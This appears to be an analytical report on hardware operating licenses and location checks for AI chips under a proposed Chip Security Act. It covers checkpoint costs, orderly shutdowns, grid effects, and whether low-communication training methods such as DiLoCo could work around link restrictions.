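Reporting is already partly in use. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it says its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, already lets customers prove the location of their chips in government audits.

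TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence reads data from the chips without changing anything on them and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Older Hopper chips, such as the H100, lack this check, so a dishonest owner could presumably falsify their reports more easily.

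The act also allows location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometers away (own arithmetic). An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without moving the chip's secret key to another device.

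Location checks are imprecise, however. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSET that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would reveal a chip's move from Singapore to Beijing, but perhaps not its move across the strait from Singapore to Malaysia. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. TecnoAndroid points out that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing hardware.

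An operating license would provide information that location checks don't. The regulator would know which chip's license had lapsed and when, and the meter could keep counting after the allowance ran out. Suppose a license covered 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, and an inspector later found that the chip had run 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the extra 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would amount to about 27 days of unlicensed use (own arithmetic). An owner who had blocked every report would still have to explain those 27 days. This would work only if the meter kept its count without power and the owner couldn't reset it.

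### Acting on a report

Officials would have to follow up on each report. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department require a notice whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. Most such failures would probably have innocent causes. If 1% of 100,000 monitored chips failed a check each month, officials would have 1,000 cases a month to sort out (own arithmetic). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the whole act would require about ten more full-time employees, who would also write the regulations and process export applications.

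Inspectors can resolve doubtful cases without checking every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large data center were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (own arithmetic). Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the act requires only that inspections be "periodic" and argues that they should be random or come at very short notice. Otherwise an owner could prepare, for example by bringing chips back from another site.

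The law can also punish the people involved, which a chip's licensing mechanism can't do. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia, and charged three more people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. A trial can discourage other smugglers, but it doesn't retrieve chips that have already reached their buyers.

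Banning further sales puts pressure on owners who need new chips. Most AI companies do, because each generation is much faster than the last. A ban has less effect on an owner who already has enough chips for the training run that matters most, since that owner would mainly lose access to spare parts.

These responses can also be slow. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In the roughly one year between the referral and the listing, an owner with enough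 chips could have completed three 100-day training runs (own arithmetic). The government already suspected the company, so another report from the chips might not have sped up the case much.

### Owners who ignore the law

People who favor restrictions reply that a report doesn't stop a chip from working if its owner ignores the law. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* attributes to Foster the idea of a kill switch that would make chips useless if they ended up in China. His bill later moved away from this, but the reasoning still applies to a thief, who can disconnect a chip and run it at full speed for years. A switch that turns the chip off when its license is missing would prevent this without anyone having to find the chip.

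How much a report achieves therefore depends on who has the chip:

| Owner of the lapsed chip | What a report can lead to | What the owner can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A company that forgot to renew | A reminder | Work as usual, which does no harm |
| A company that refuses to follow safety rules | Fines, a court order, a ban on new chips | Train at full speed until the authorities act |
| A smuggler's customer | Charges against the smugglers, no further shipments | Keep using the chips |
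| A hostile government | Sanctions or diplomatic pressure | Keep using the chips |

Reporting is clearly the best response to a company that forgot to renew its license. It may also be enough for a company that breaks the rules openly, if a court can act within days. The same is true of a general pause, because the regulator would know most of the owners and could send inspectors or have the power cut. But if the danger was a training run due to finish next week, a restriction would help only if the chips' remaining allowances ran out before then.

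A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a report when the license lapses and restricting the chip only if the owner doesn't respond within a month. This would spare honest owners most accidental shutdowns. It would not satisfy Nvidia, because the chip would still need built-in hardware for the restriction, which an attacker could try to use.

Leaving the restriction out would also be hard to reverse. A government that chose reporting alone might change its mind after a serious incident, when millions of chips were already in use. Petrie's firmware design suggests that some of those chips could still get a restriction through an update, but only if their owners installed it.

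## Whether running jobs can be stopped without loss

Most of the restrictions can interrupt a job that is running when a license lapses. A full halt stops it immediately, and a large training run fails almost as quickly if its chips lose the links between racks. The owner then loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Hardware failures already cause such losses every day, but a badly designed license could make them far more frequent.

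### What a checkpoint contains

A training run can resume properly only if the checkpoint holds everything the next step depends on. Besides the weights, this includes the optimizer's high-precision copy of them, its two running averages for each weight, the current learning rate, and the run's place in the training data. The checkpoint doesn't need the gradients, because every step computes new ones.

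*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights at about 840 GB, or 12 bytes per weight. A checkpoint for Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights from the AI company Reflection, needed 7.7 terabytes (7,700 GB), according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the 6,144 GPUs that trained Beam shared the checkpoint evenly, each would hold only about 1.25 GB (own arithmetic).

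The simplest way to save is to stop training while the chips write their shares to storage. For the model with 70 billion weights, such a blocking save takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to the guide. Asynchronous saving shortens the pause because training stops only while the chips copy their data to the servers' ordinary memory. The servers then write it to storage while training continues. The method in *DataStates-LLM* (2026) starts the next step before the copying has finished, which works because the weights don't change until the optimizer update at the end of the step. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that asynchronous saving cut total training time by 4% for one model and 9% for another, compared with blocking saves every 30 minutes.

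Operators can also keep recent checkpoints in memory, where a job can reload them quickly. ByteDance stores backup copies in its servers' memory and on their local disks, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). However, a job can't use a checkpoint if any GPU's part of it is missing. In an example from *BitSnap* (2025), one of four GPUs fails to copy its data at step 100, so all four have to go back to the copy from step 80.

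Saving after every step would almost eliminate lost work, but it can be very slow. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) describes a test with a small model on four GPUs, in which a training step took one second without a save and ten seconds when training paused for the save. When the save ran alongside training, a step took 8 to 12 seconds because the copying competed with it. An owner who doesn't know when a stop will come therefore usually has to risk losing some work.

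### How a job restarts

When a chip fails during synchronous training, the operator's software usually restarts the whole job. It has to detect the failure, shut down the remaining programs, find a replacement chip, start the programs again, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps.

During Beam's first stage of training, Reflection's job restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. After that step, the chips took 34 minutes to regain 90% of their normal speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%, so a typical restart took roughly an hour in all. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before returning to full speed.

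The table compares Beam with the cluster of Nvidia B200 GPUs described in *From Detection to Recovery*:

| Run | Checkpoint size | Time between saves | Cost of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, first stage (6,144 GPUs) | 7.7 TB | 250 steps | About 10 minutes to the first new step, about an hour in all |
| Beam, reinforcement learning (10,500 GPUs) | 14.5 TB | 2 steps | At most two training steps repeated, plus the restart itself |
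| B200 cluster (480 GPUs in use) | 1.3 TB | 1.4 to 3.3 hours | 31 minutes (median) to load the checkpoint and data |

The B200 cluster also had only three spare servers, because its training job needed 60 of the 63 at once. If licenses had lapsed on chips in four servers, and a lapse meant a full halt, the job could not have restarted until one of those servers was working again.

### How often to save

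An operator who saves often spends more time saving, while one who saves rarely loses more work in each failure. Engineers balance these costs with the Young-Daly rule, named after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. Let *C* be the time that a save holds up training, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the time between saves. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the operator's time. A failure at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, and one failure happens every *M*, so the lost work takes up a share *T*/2*M*. The total is:

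cost = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Restarts add a further cost, but it doesn't depend on *T*. To find the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

−*C*/*T*<sup>2</sup> + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *T* = √(2*CM*)

Training wastes the least time when saves are spaced so that saving takes as much time, on average, as redoing work lost to failures. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives this rule for Ling-1T, a trillion-weight model whose developers saved its training progress every 48 minutes.

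*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. The mean time between failures was therefore about 186 minutes. If each save had paused training for one minute, the best interval between saves would have been √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. An unannounced stop would then have destroyed about 10 minutes of work on average, in addition to the time needed to restart (own arithmetic).

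The one-minute pause is an assumption, and probably pessimistic. At that length, saving and lost work would together take up about 10% of the time, before counting restarts, yet Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. With a ten-second pause, the best interval between saves falls to about 8 minutes and the average loss to 4 minutes of work (own arithmetic).

Operators don't always follow the rule. The B200 cluster had a failure about every 56 hours, and each save took 18 to 32 seconds. Under the rule, its operators should have saved every 45 minutes, but during most of the training they saved every 134. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work. When the operators later shortened the interval to 82 minutes, saving and lost work together took up 1.82% of the time, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%. Owners who expected sudden lapses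 could also reduce their losses by saving more often, and the extra saves would take little time.

The rule is less useful for the largest clusters, where restarts account for most of the lost time. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes (own arithmetic). Even perfect checkpoints wouldn't help much if each restart took an hour. A company that trains at this scale needs more reliable chips, faster restarts or a way to continue without the failed chips, and any of these would also lessen the effect of an accidental lapse.

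### What a warning is worth

With a warning, the owner can save just before the stop and lose little more than the time the save takes. *TrainMover* (2024) similarly distinguishes planned interruptions, such as maintenance, from failures that crash a job without notice. On the B200 cluster, operators lost 3 to 6 minutes of work when they ended a run shortly after a save, while some unexpected failures destroyed 2 to 3 hours.

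For a job that saves often, though, restarting takes longer than redoing the lost work. In the Llama 3 example, a sudden lapse would delay the job by about 70 minutes if a restart took an hour, as it did for Beam. A warning would reduce the delay to about 61 minutes (own arithmetic).

This weakens the objection that a halt would ruin an expensive training run. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted nearly eight times a day, but it needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Power faults made Reflection's entire fleet unusable several times, roughly as an unannounced lapse across a whole cluster would. One more sudden stop would hardly matter to either company if its checkpoints were intact.

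Some licenses will lapse without warning. Petrie suggests comparing several meter readings on a chip to detect tampering, and if they disagree, the chip might cancel the rest of its license. A faulty sensor could then stop an honest owner's chip at any moment. Only frequent checkpoints can limit the work lost this way, so a license scheme can't rely on warnings alone.

### Thousands of licenses, one job

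The more serious danger to a training run is that its chips' licenses expire at different times. Suppose each of the 16,384 chips in the Llama 3 run had a seven-day license, the expirations were evenly spread, and nobody renewed early. One license would expire every 37 seconds (own arithmetic), so a job that needed ten minutes to restart after each expiration would never complete another step.

Spare licenses stored on each chip would prevent this failure, but the other chips would still have to wait whenever one loaded its next license. If loading took one second, the job would lose about 2.7% of its time with licenses expiring at different times, but only one second a week if they all expired together (own arithmetic).

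Even if a regulator issues equal licenses and the owner loads them at the same time, the licenses will lapse at different times if the chips count clock cycles. Meta noticed that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because GPUs adjust their clocks as they get hotter. If one chip runs 1% faster than another on average, their seven-day licenses will lapse about 1.7 hours apart (own arithmetic). A chip that replaces a faulty one would also lapse later than its neighbors if it came with a fresh license. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 interruptions, or about 19 a week.

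The training software could handle this by reading every chip's remaining allowance and planning around the lowest. The owner would then renew all the licenses before that chip ran out, or stop the whole job once. The regulator could also give replacement chips smaller licenses, so that they run out at the same time as the others. Petrie's license format would allow this, because each license specifies its own number of cycles.

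Reflection's training run for Beam crashed when some of the digital credentials its servers used to prove their identity to other systems expired. The engineers then made the software wait and try again when a request failed. This fix came too late for the software version they had frozen for the run, so they had to add it during training. An operating license would need the same tolerance for delays from the start.

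### An orderly stop

A chip in Petrie's firmware design halts as soon as its meter reaches zero, with no separate stage for saving. A safer design would add a drain period, in which the job can save its state and stop. The sequence might be:

1. **Warning.** Several days before the lapse, the chip reports its remaining allowance to the owner. If no license arrives, it sends a final warning about 15 minutes before the end. The training software treats the earliest final warning on any chip as a warning for the whole job.
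2. **Save.** The job finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint. The software confirms that every chip's share has reached storage.
3. **Stop of new work.** The chip accepts no new programs but completes those already running.
4. **Restriction.** The chip halts, slows down or loses its links, depending on the rule.

Fifteen minutes should be enough for most training runs to save a checkpoint. At the B200 cluster's average writing speed of 40 GB a second, Beam's 7.7 TB checkpoint would take a little over three minutes (own arithmetic). But saves could take longer during a general pause, when many jobs might try to save at once. Even on the B200 cluster, which ran one large job, write requests spent 93% of their time waiting in a queue because so many servers were writing at once. Methods that spread a save over several steps, such as the one in *GoCkpt* (2025), reduce the pause in normal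 training but may take longer to complete a checkpoint. An owner who used such a method would probably want to switch to an ordinary blocking save after the final warning.

#### What has to keep working

A few functions should keep working under the restriction in case the save fails. The chip's memory needs power to keep its contents, and the server must be able to read them. The server needs its own connection to storage, which a license on the accelerator wouldn't normally affect. The chip must also be able to accept a new license and report why it stopped.

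A few minutes of access would be more than enough to copy a chip's memory. An H100's PCIe connection carries 64 GB a second in each direction, so copying all 80 GB to the server would take at least 1.25 seconds (own arithmetic). Reflection's software already separates this copying from the writing to storage. Once the data is in the server's memory, an independent program writes it to storage, even if the training job has crashed.

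Readable memory might even let an owner recover from a halt without warning. If the chips stopped during a forward or backward pass, the weights from the previous step would still be intact. If they stopped during the optimizer update, only some weights would be updated, so the owner would have to go back to the last checkpoint. Ordinary training software probably can't recover a job this way, because a failed chip's memory is often unreadable.

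If a new license arrived within a few seconds, the job might also continue where it stopped. A longer halt would force a restart, because training software times out when a chip doesn't respond. Meta's system, for example, automatically ended operations that had stalled, and after one kind of network fault, Reflection's job hung until a watchdog program killed it.

#### How an owner could abuse it

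An owner could misuse a drain period to keep computing. The chip can't easily tell whether a program is saving a checkpoint or training for another 15 minutes, for the same reasons it can't easily tell training from inference. The simplest defense is to count the drain period as part of the licensed cycles instead of adding it after they run out. In a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, the last 15 minutes are about 0.15% of the total (own arithmetic). An owner who spent them on training would get no more computing than the license already allowed, and would risk losing unsaved work.

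A drain period that begins after the lapse is more dangerous. If the chip allowed 15 minutes of computing whenever it started without a license, the owner could switch it off and on to get another 15. If each restart took two minutes, the chip would run about 88% of the time (own arithmetic). To prevent this, the chip would have to record that it had used its drain period, in memory that the owner couldn't reset.

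An owner could also claim that a save had failed and ask for more time. The regulator could grant one very short license, perhaps for 10 minutes, and investigate an owner who kept asking. If the chip's memory stayed readable, the regulator could refuse, since the owner could still retrieve the data.

Running jobs need less of this kind of protection when the restriction is milder than a halt. A throttled chip can still save its checkpoint, though more slowly. A chip that has lost its links to other chips can still send its share of the checkpoint to the server over PCIe.

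### Services and simulations

A service that runs a finished model has much less to save, because the owner already has copies of the weights. If a chip stops while writing an answer, the service can send the question to another chip and start over. The user waits longer, and the partial answer is lost.

Beam's reinforcement learning shows that inference and training fail differently. About 80% of the job's resources were used for inference to generate rollouts, and the rest were used to update the model. When a chip used for inference failed, the software could replace it without restarting the training, but interrupted rollouts had to start again from the original prompt. When one large fault disabled several racks, the job lost about 7% of the rollout groups in a batch, which Reflection considered acceptable.

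When a service runs many copies of a model, the licenses for chips that share a copy should expire together, but the licenses for different copies should expire at different times. If the service ran 100 copies and lost one at a time, the other 99 could handle nearly all the questions, whereas losing all 100 at once would leave every question unanswered.

The steps of an orderly stop also change order. The service should first stop accepting new questions, then let the chips finish the answers they have begun, and only then restrict the chips. Reflection retires clusters of its test environments this way, sending new tasks elsewhere and letting the running ones finish. Most chatbot answers would finish within a 15-minute drain period, but an AI agent that had been working on a task for hours might not. Its software would need to save its progress so that the agent could continue on another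 chip.

Scientific simulations are more like training, since each step builds on the last. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) finds that the Young-Daly rule also applies when a project measures its computing use in node-hours (one server running for one hour) instead of elapsed time. But not every scientific program saves its state. If a 40-hour simulation without checkpoints stopped after 39 hours, the researchers would lose all of that work, and a 15-minute warning wouldn't help them.

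A check before such jobs begin would protect them better. The software that assigns jobs to chips could read each chip's remaining allowance and block a 40-hour job from starting on a chip with only 30 hours left. The researchers could then renew the license or choose a different chip. For urgent work, such as a weather forecast, they would also need a spare chip, because a forecast that resumes a day later is useless even if no data has been lost.

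### When a data center's power drops

A stop that is harmless to the job can still disrupt the electricity grid. If 100,000 accelerators draw one kilowatt each, they use 100 megawatts (MW), not counting the rest of the data center (own arithmetic). When they all stop at once, power plants can't reduce their output instantly. Nvidia warns in a post for developers that this leaves excess energy with no outlet. Other customers may notice sudden changes in voltage.

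Utilities sometimes limit how quickly a large customer can reduce its demand, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by contributors from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Utilities also compare a customer's planned and actual use over periods of 5 to 15 minutes, and can charge a penalty for a large deviation. If a utility allowed a reduction of 20 MW a minute, a data center using 200 MW would need at least 10 minutes to shut down (own arithmetic).

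Large training runs already cause sudden drops in power use. During Llama 3's training, power use could change by tens of megawatts when the job started or stopped, or when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint. If a lapsed license stopped one such job, that would be nothing new for the grid. A general pause could be much worse, because it might stop many larger data centers in the same region at once.

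#### Swings that repeat

Repeated swings in demand cause a separate problem. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of those frequencies can make them oscillate more and more strongly. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida started an oscillation that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. Choukse and colleagues, citing a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, put the source at about 200 MW. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but they warn that a large training job could produce stronger swings.

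Throttling a lapsed chip by duty cycling, in which it alternates between working and idling, makes its power demand swing. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings from one large training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to some of the frequencies at which the grid naturally oscillates. Thousands of lapsed chips switching on and off together once a second would produce a swing in the same range. A designer could avoid this by staggering the chips' start times so that total demand stayed roughly constant.

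#### A gradual shutdown

Nvidia's GB200 accelerators have a feature that could make the drop in power from a sudden stop more gradual. The operator sets a minimum power level, a "stop delay" and a maximum rate of decrease. When the work ends, the chip keeps drawing the minimum power for the length of the delay, then reduces it gradually. This wastes electricity. In one simulation of a training job, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out with use, but a rare license lapse would add little wear.

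The feature helps only if the restriction leaves the chip's power controller working. Choukse and colleagues also developed a software version, Firefly, that runs unnecessary matrix multiplications whenever the real work pauses. Firefly would fail under a full halt, because a halted chip can't multiply matrices. If the restriction exempted Firefly, an owner could try to pass off useful work as filler. The hardware version therefore suits an operating license better, but older chips such as the H100 would need another solution.

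Batteries in the racks could absorb the extra power without wasting it. They suit the short, frequent swings of normal training, but batteries large enough for a complete shutdown would be expensive and bulky. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining smaller batteries with power smoothing on the chips.

Power demand falls when the job stops, so restricting each chip more slowly doesn't solve the problem by itself. If 100,000 chips finish a checkpoint and go idle together, demand drops all at once, even if some of their licenses don't lapse until ten minutes later. The owner has to reduce the load gradually during the drain period, for example by keeping some chips busy with other work while the rest shut down. The drain period should be long enough to both save the job and reduce the power.

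A regulator could reduce the risk further by choosing when the licenses expire. Licenses for all the chips in one training job should expire together, but those for different data centers don't have to. If 50 data centers used 200 MW each, and one shut down every half hour, the whole group would stop in about a day (own arithmetic). The regulator could give grid operators the schedule in advance, with some allowance for meters that run slightly fast or slow.

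Data centers should also restart on a schedule after a pause, so new licenses shouldn't take effect everywhere at once. Nvidia says power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

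## Whether frontier training can run over slow links

A chip that loses its fast links to other racks can't keep up with a training run that pools results at every step. But developers can change how they train, and some had to when American export controls limited link speed.

### The H800 and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, so a chip with slow enough links could still go to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had slower NVLink connections.

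A year later the department dropped the bandwidth criterion. The new rule could restrict a chip based on its arithmetic speed alone or its "performance density", which is arithmetic speed relative to the chip's area. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as an attempt to counter workarounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau also says it wanted to simplify calculations for exporters.

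Link speed may still matter for training. An export rule can ban a fast chip outright, so it doesn't need a bandwidth test. But a license that restricts a chip's links when it lapses is meant to leave the chip's arithmetic alone, and it can slow the links far more than Nvidia did.

Large training runs often use tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix multiplication among several chips. Those chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, so operators normally keep them in one server, where the links are fastest. Meta used tensor parallelism for Llama 3. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained V3, a model with 671 billion weights, on H800s. It did not use tensor parallelism because the H800 has slower NVLink, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026).

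DeepSeek instead spread the model's layers, and the experts within layers, across different chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Sending tokens to experts on other servers also takes bandwidth, so DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

These changes reduced traffic, but DeepSeek's chips still exchanged data at every step. A lapsed license could leave them with far less bandwidth. Avraham and colleagues put typical link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server, tens of gigabytes a second between servers, and hundreds of megabits a second over the internet. An internet connection is therefore roughly 1,000 times slower than the network between servers (own arithmetic). The earlier example's limit of 10 million bytes a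 second per rack is even lower than these internet speeds.

Ordinary training would be impractical at such speeds however the layers were arranged. The research organization Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model of V3's size over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days.

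### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training avoids most of those exchanges. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It builds on federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to one place, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and training goes in rounds:

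1. All groups start the round with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own share of the data for *H* steps without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and they use an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with.
4. The groups average these differences, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights. This is the outer step.
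5. Every group loads the updated weights and begins the next round.

If there are *M* groups, θ<sub>start</sub> stands for the starting weights and θ<sub>m</sub> for the weights that group *m* has reached, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two groups finish their inner steps with 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Subtracting that average from the starting weight would give 0.93, the midpoint of the two results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives much better models than plain averaging.

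The groups communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, which divides their traffic by *H*. According to Epoch AI, *H* could be as high as 500 in the original experiments with only a small loss of quality. Some loss is hard to avoid because the groups' copies of the model diverge during the inner steps, so each group calculates its changes for a slightly different model.

DiLoCo lowers the total amount of traffic, but each exchange is as large as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues, so the traffic is low and steady instead of coming in a burst every few hours. An owner could use this method to get around a cap on peak speed, but a cap on total volume is harder to avoid.

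### A trillion weights over a slow link

To see how much difference the interval makes, suppose several groups each train a copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights. Each copy is 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. In a common method of averaging, each group's link has to carry roughly twice that amount, so a full averaging takes about 320 seconds.

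If a training step takes ten seconds and the groups exchange results after every step, the 320-second wait for each exchange makes training 33 times slower. If they exchange results every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 320, which adds about 6% to the training time.

The table repeats the calculation for slower links. The last row uses the earlier rack limit of 10 million bytes a second, which is 80 megabits a second. The last two columns give the training time as a multiple of the time without any waiting (own arithmetic):

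| Link speed for each group | One full averaging | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 5.3 minutes | 33 | 1.06 |
| 10 gigabits a second | 53 minutes | 321 | 1.6 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 8.9 hours | 3,200 | 7.4 |
| 80 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 40,000 | 81 |

A regulator who limited each group to 100 gigabits per second would stop ordinary training but barely slow DiLoCo. At 80 megabits per second, even DiLoCo would be impractical in this simple form.

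#### Smaller updates

Developers can also shrink each exchange, commonly by rounding the numbers to a shorter format or sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. It divides most of the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per weight. That is about 1/146 of the data needed to send every value in 32 bits (own arithmetic). Each group stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes eventually get through.

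This compression would shrink an update to the trillion-weight model from 2,000 GB to about 27 GB. A rack limited to 10 million bytes a second could send it in 46 minutes. Since 500 training steps take 83 minutes, the rack could send one update while it worked on the next (own arithmetic).

Receiving the other groups' updates is harder. If each of the roughly 1,400 racks in a cluster of 100,000 chips downloaded 27 GB from each of the others, one exchange would take about 44 days. A central server could merge the updates first, but different racks would choose different weights to send, so the merged update might cover nearly the whole model. An update that large would be 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, and a rack would need about 14 hours to download it. The run would then take roughly 11 times as long as normal (own arithmetic). Compressing the merged update further would save time but probably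 reduce quality.

This estimate combines 500 inner steps with SparseLoCo's compression, and nobody seems to have tested that combination on a model of this size. The largest SparseLoCo run used 30 inner steps, and with that number the same limit would slow training much more.

### Training runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest such run with published results. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a central program scored the contributions and picked the best for each round. The table compares this run with three others. The last column gives the total computing, estimated as six operations per weight for each training token (own arithmetic).

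| Run | Weights and training data | Groups | Links | Cost of slow links | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 | Internet | About 18% of the time spent on exchanges | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 | Internet | About 5.5% of the time spent on exchanges | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
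| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 5 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 8 | Data-center network | No clear loss of quality | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors, each with part of the model | Internet | 37% less efficient than a central cluster | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Each group in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight Nvidia B200s. The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues say no group used more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those limits seem too low for a 70-second exchange. At 0.22 bits per weight, an update is about 2 GB, so uploading it at the stated speed would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. The figures fit if the limits applied to each of a group's eight chips instead of the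 whole group (own arithmetic). Each group would then have needed about 4 gigabits a second for downloads, which is more than most homes have but very little for a data center.

The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2. Llama 2 beat it by more than a point on three of the seven tests. The models had different training data, and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. The run does show that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size. An earlier attempt, Consilience, had 40 billion weights and 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, yet scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing among four answers.

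Google's experiment offers better evidence on quality, because Douillard and colleagues also trained the same models in the ordinary way. With eight groups, the 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8% on language tests and 58.8% on tests with images, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. The results were also close for models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and for mixture-of-experts models. The groups needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

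Google's method also deals with groups that fail or fall behind. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and leaves out the rest, so no group has to wait for the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that continued with fewer chips after each failure. Under a licensing scheme, an accidental license lapse would similarly stop one group while the others carried on.

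The same feature would help an owner evade a restriction. The central program runs on ordinary processors, which an operating license on accelerators would not affect. Updates could reach it by the detour described earlier, through the servers' main processors. The restriction would therefore have to limit the volume of data on that route as well as cut the direct links between chips.

#### How far behind the frontier

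All of these runs were small. If every group in the Covenant-72B run had eight chips, no more than 160 chips contributed at once (own arithmetic), whereas a frontier run may use more than 100,000. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those internet runs.

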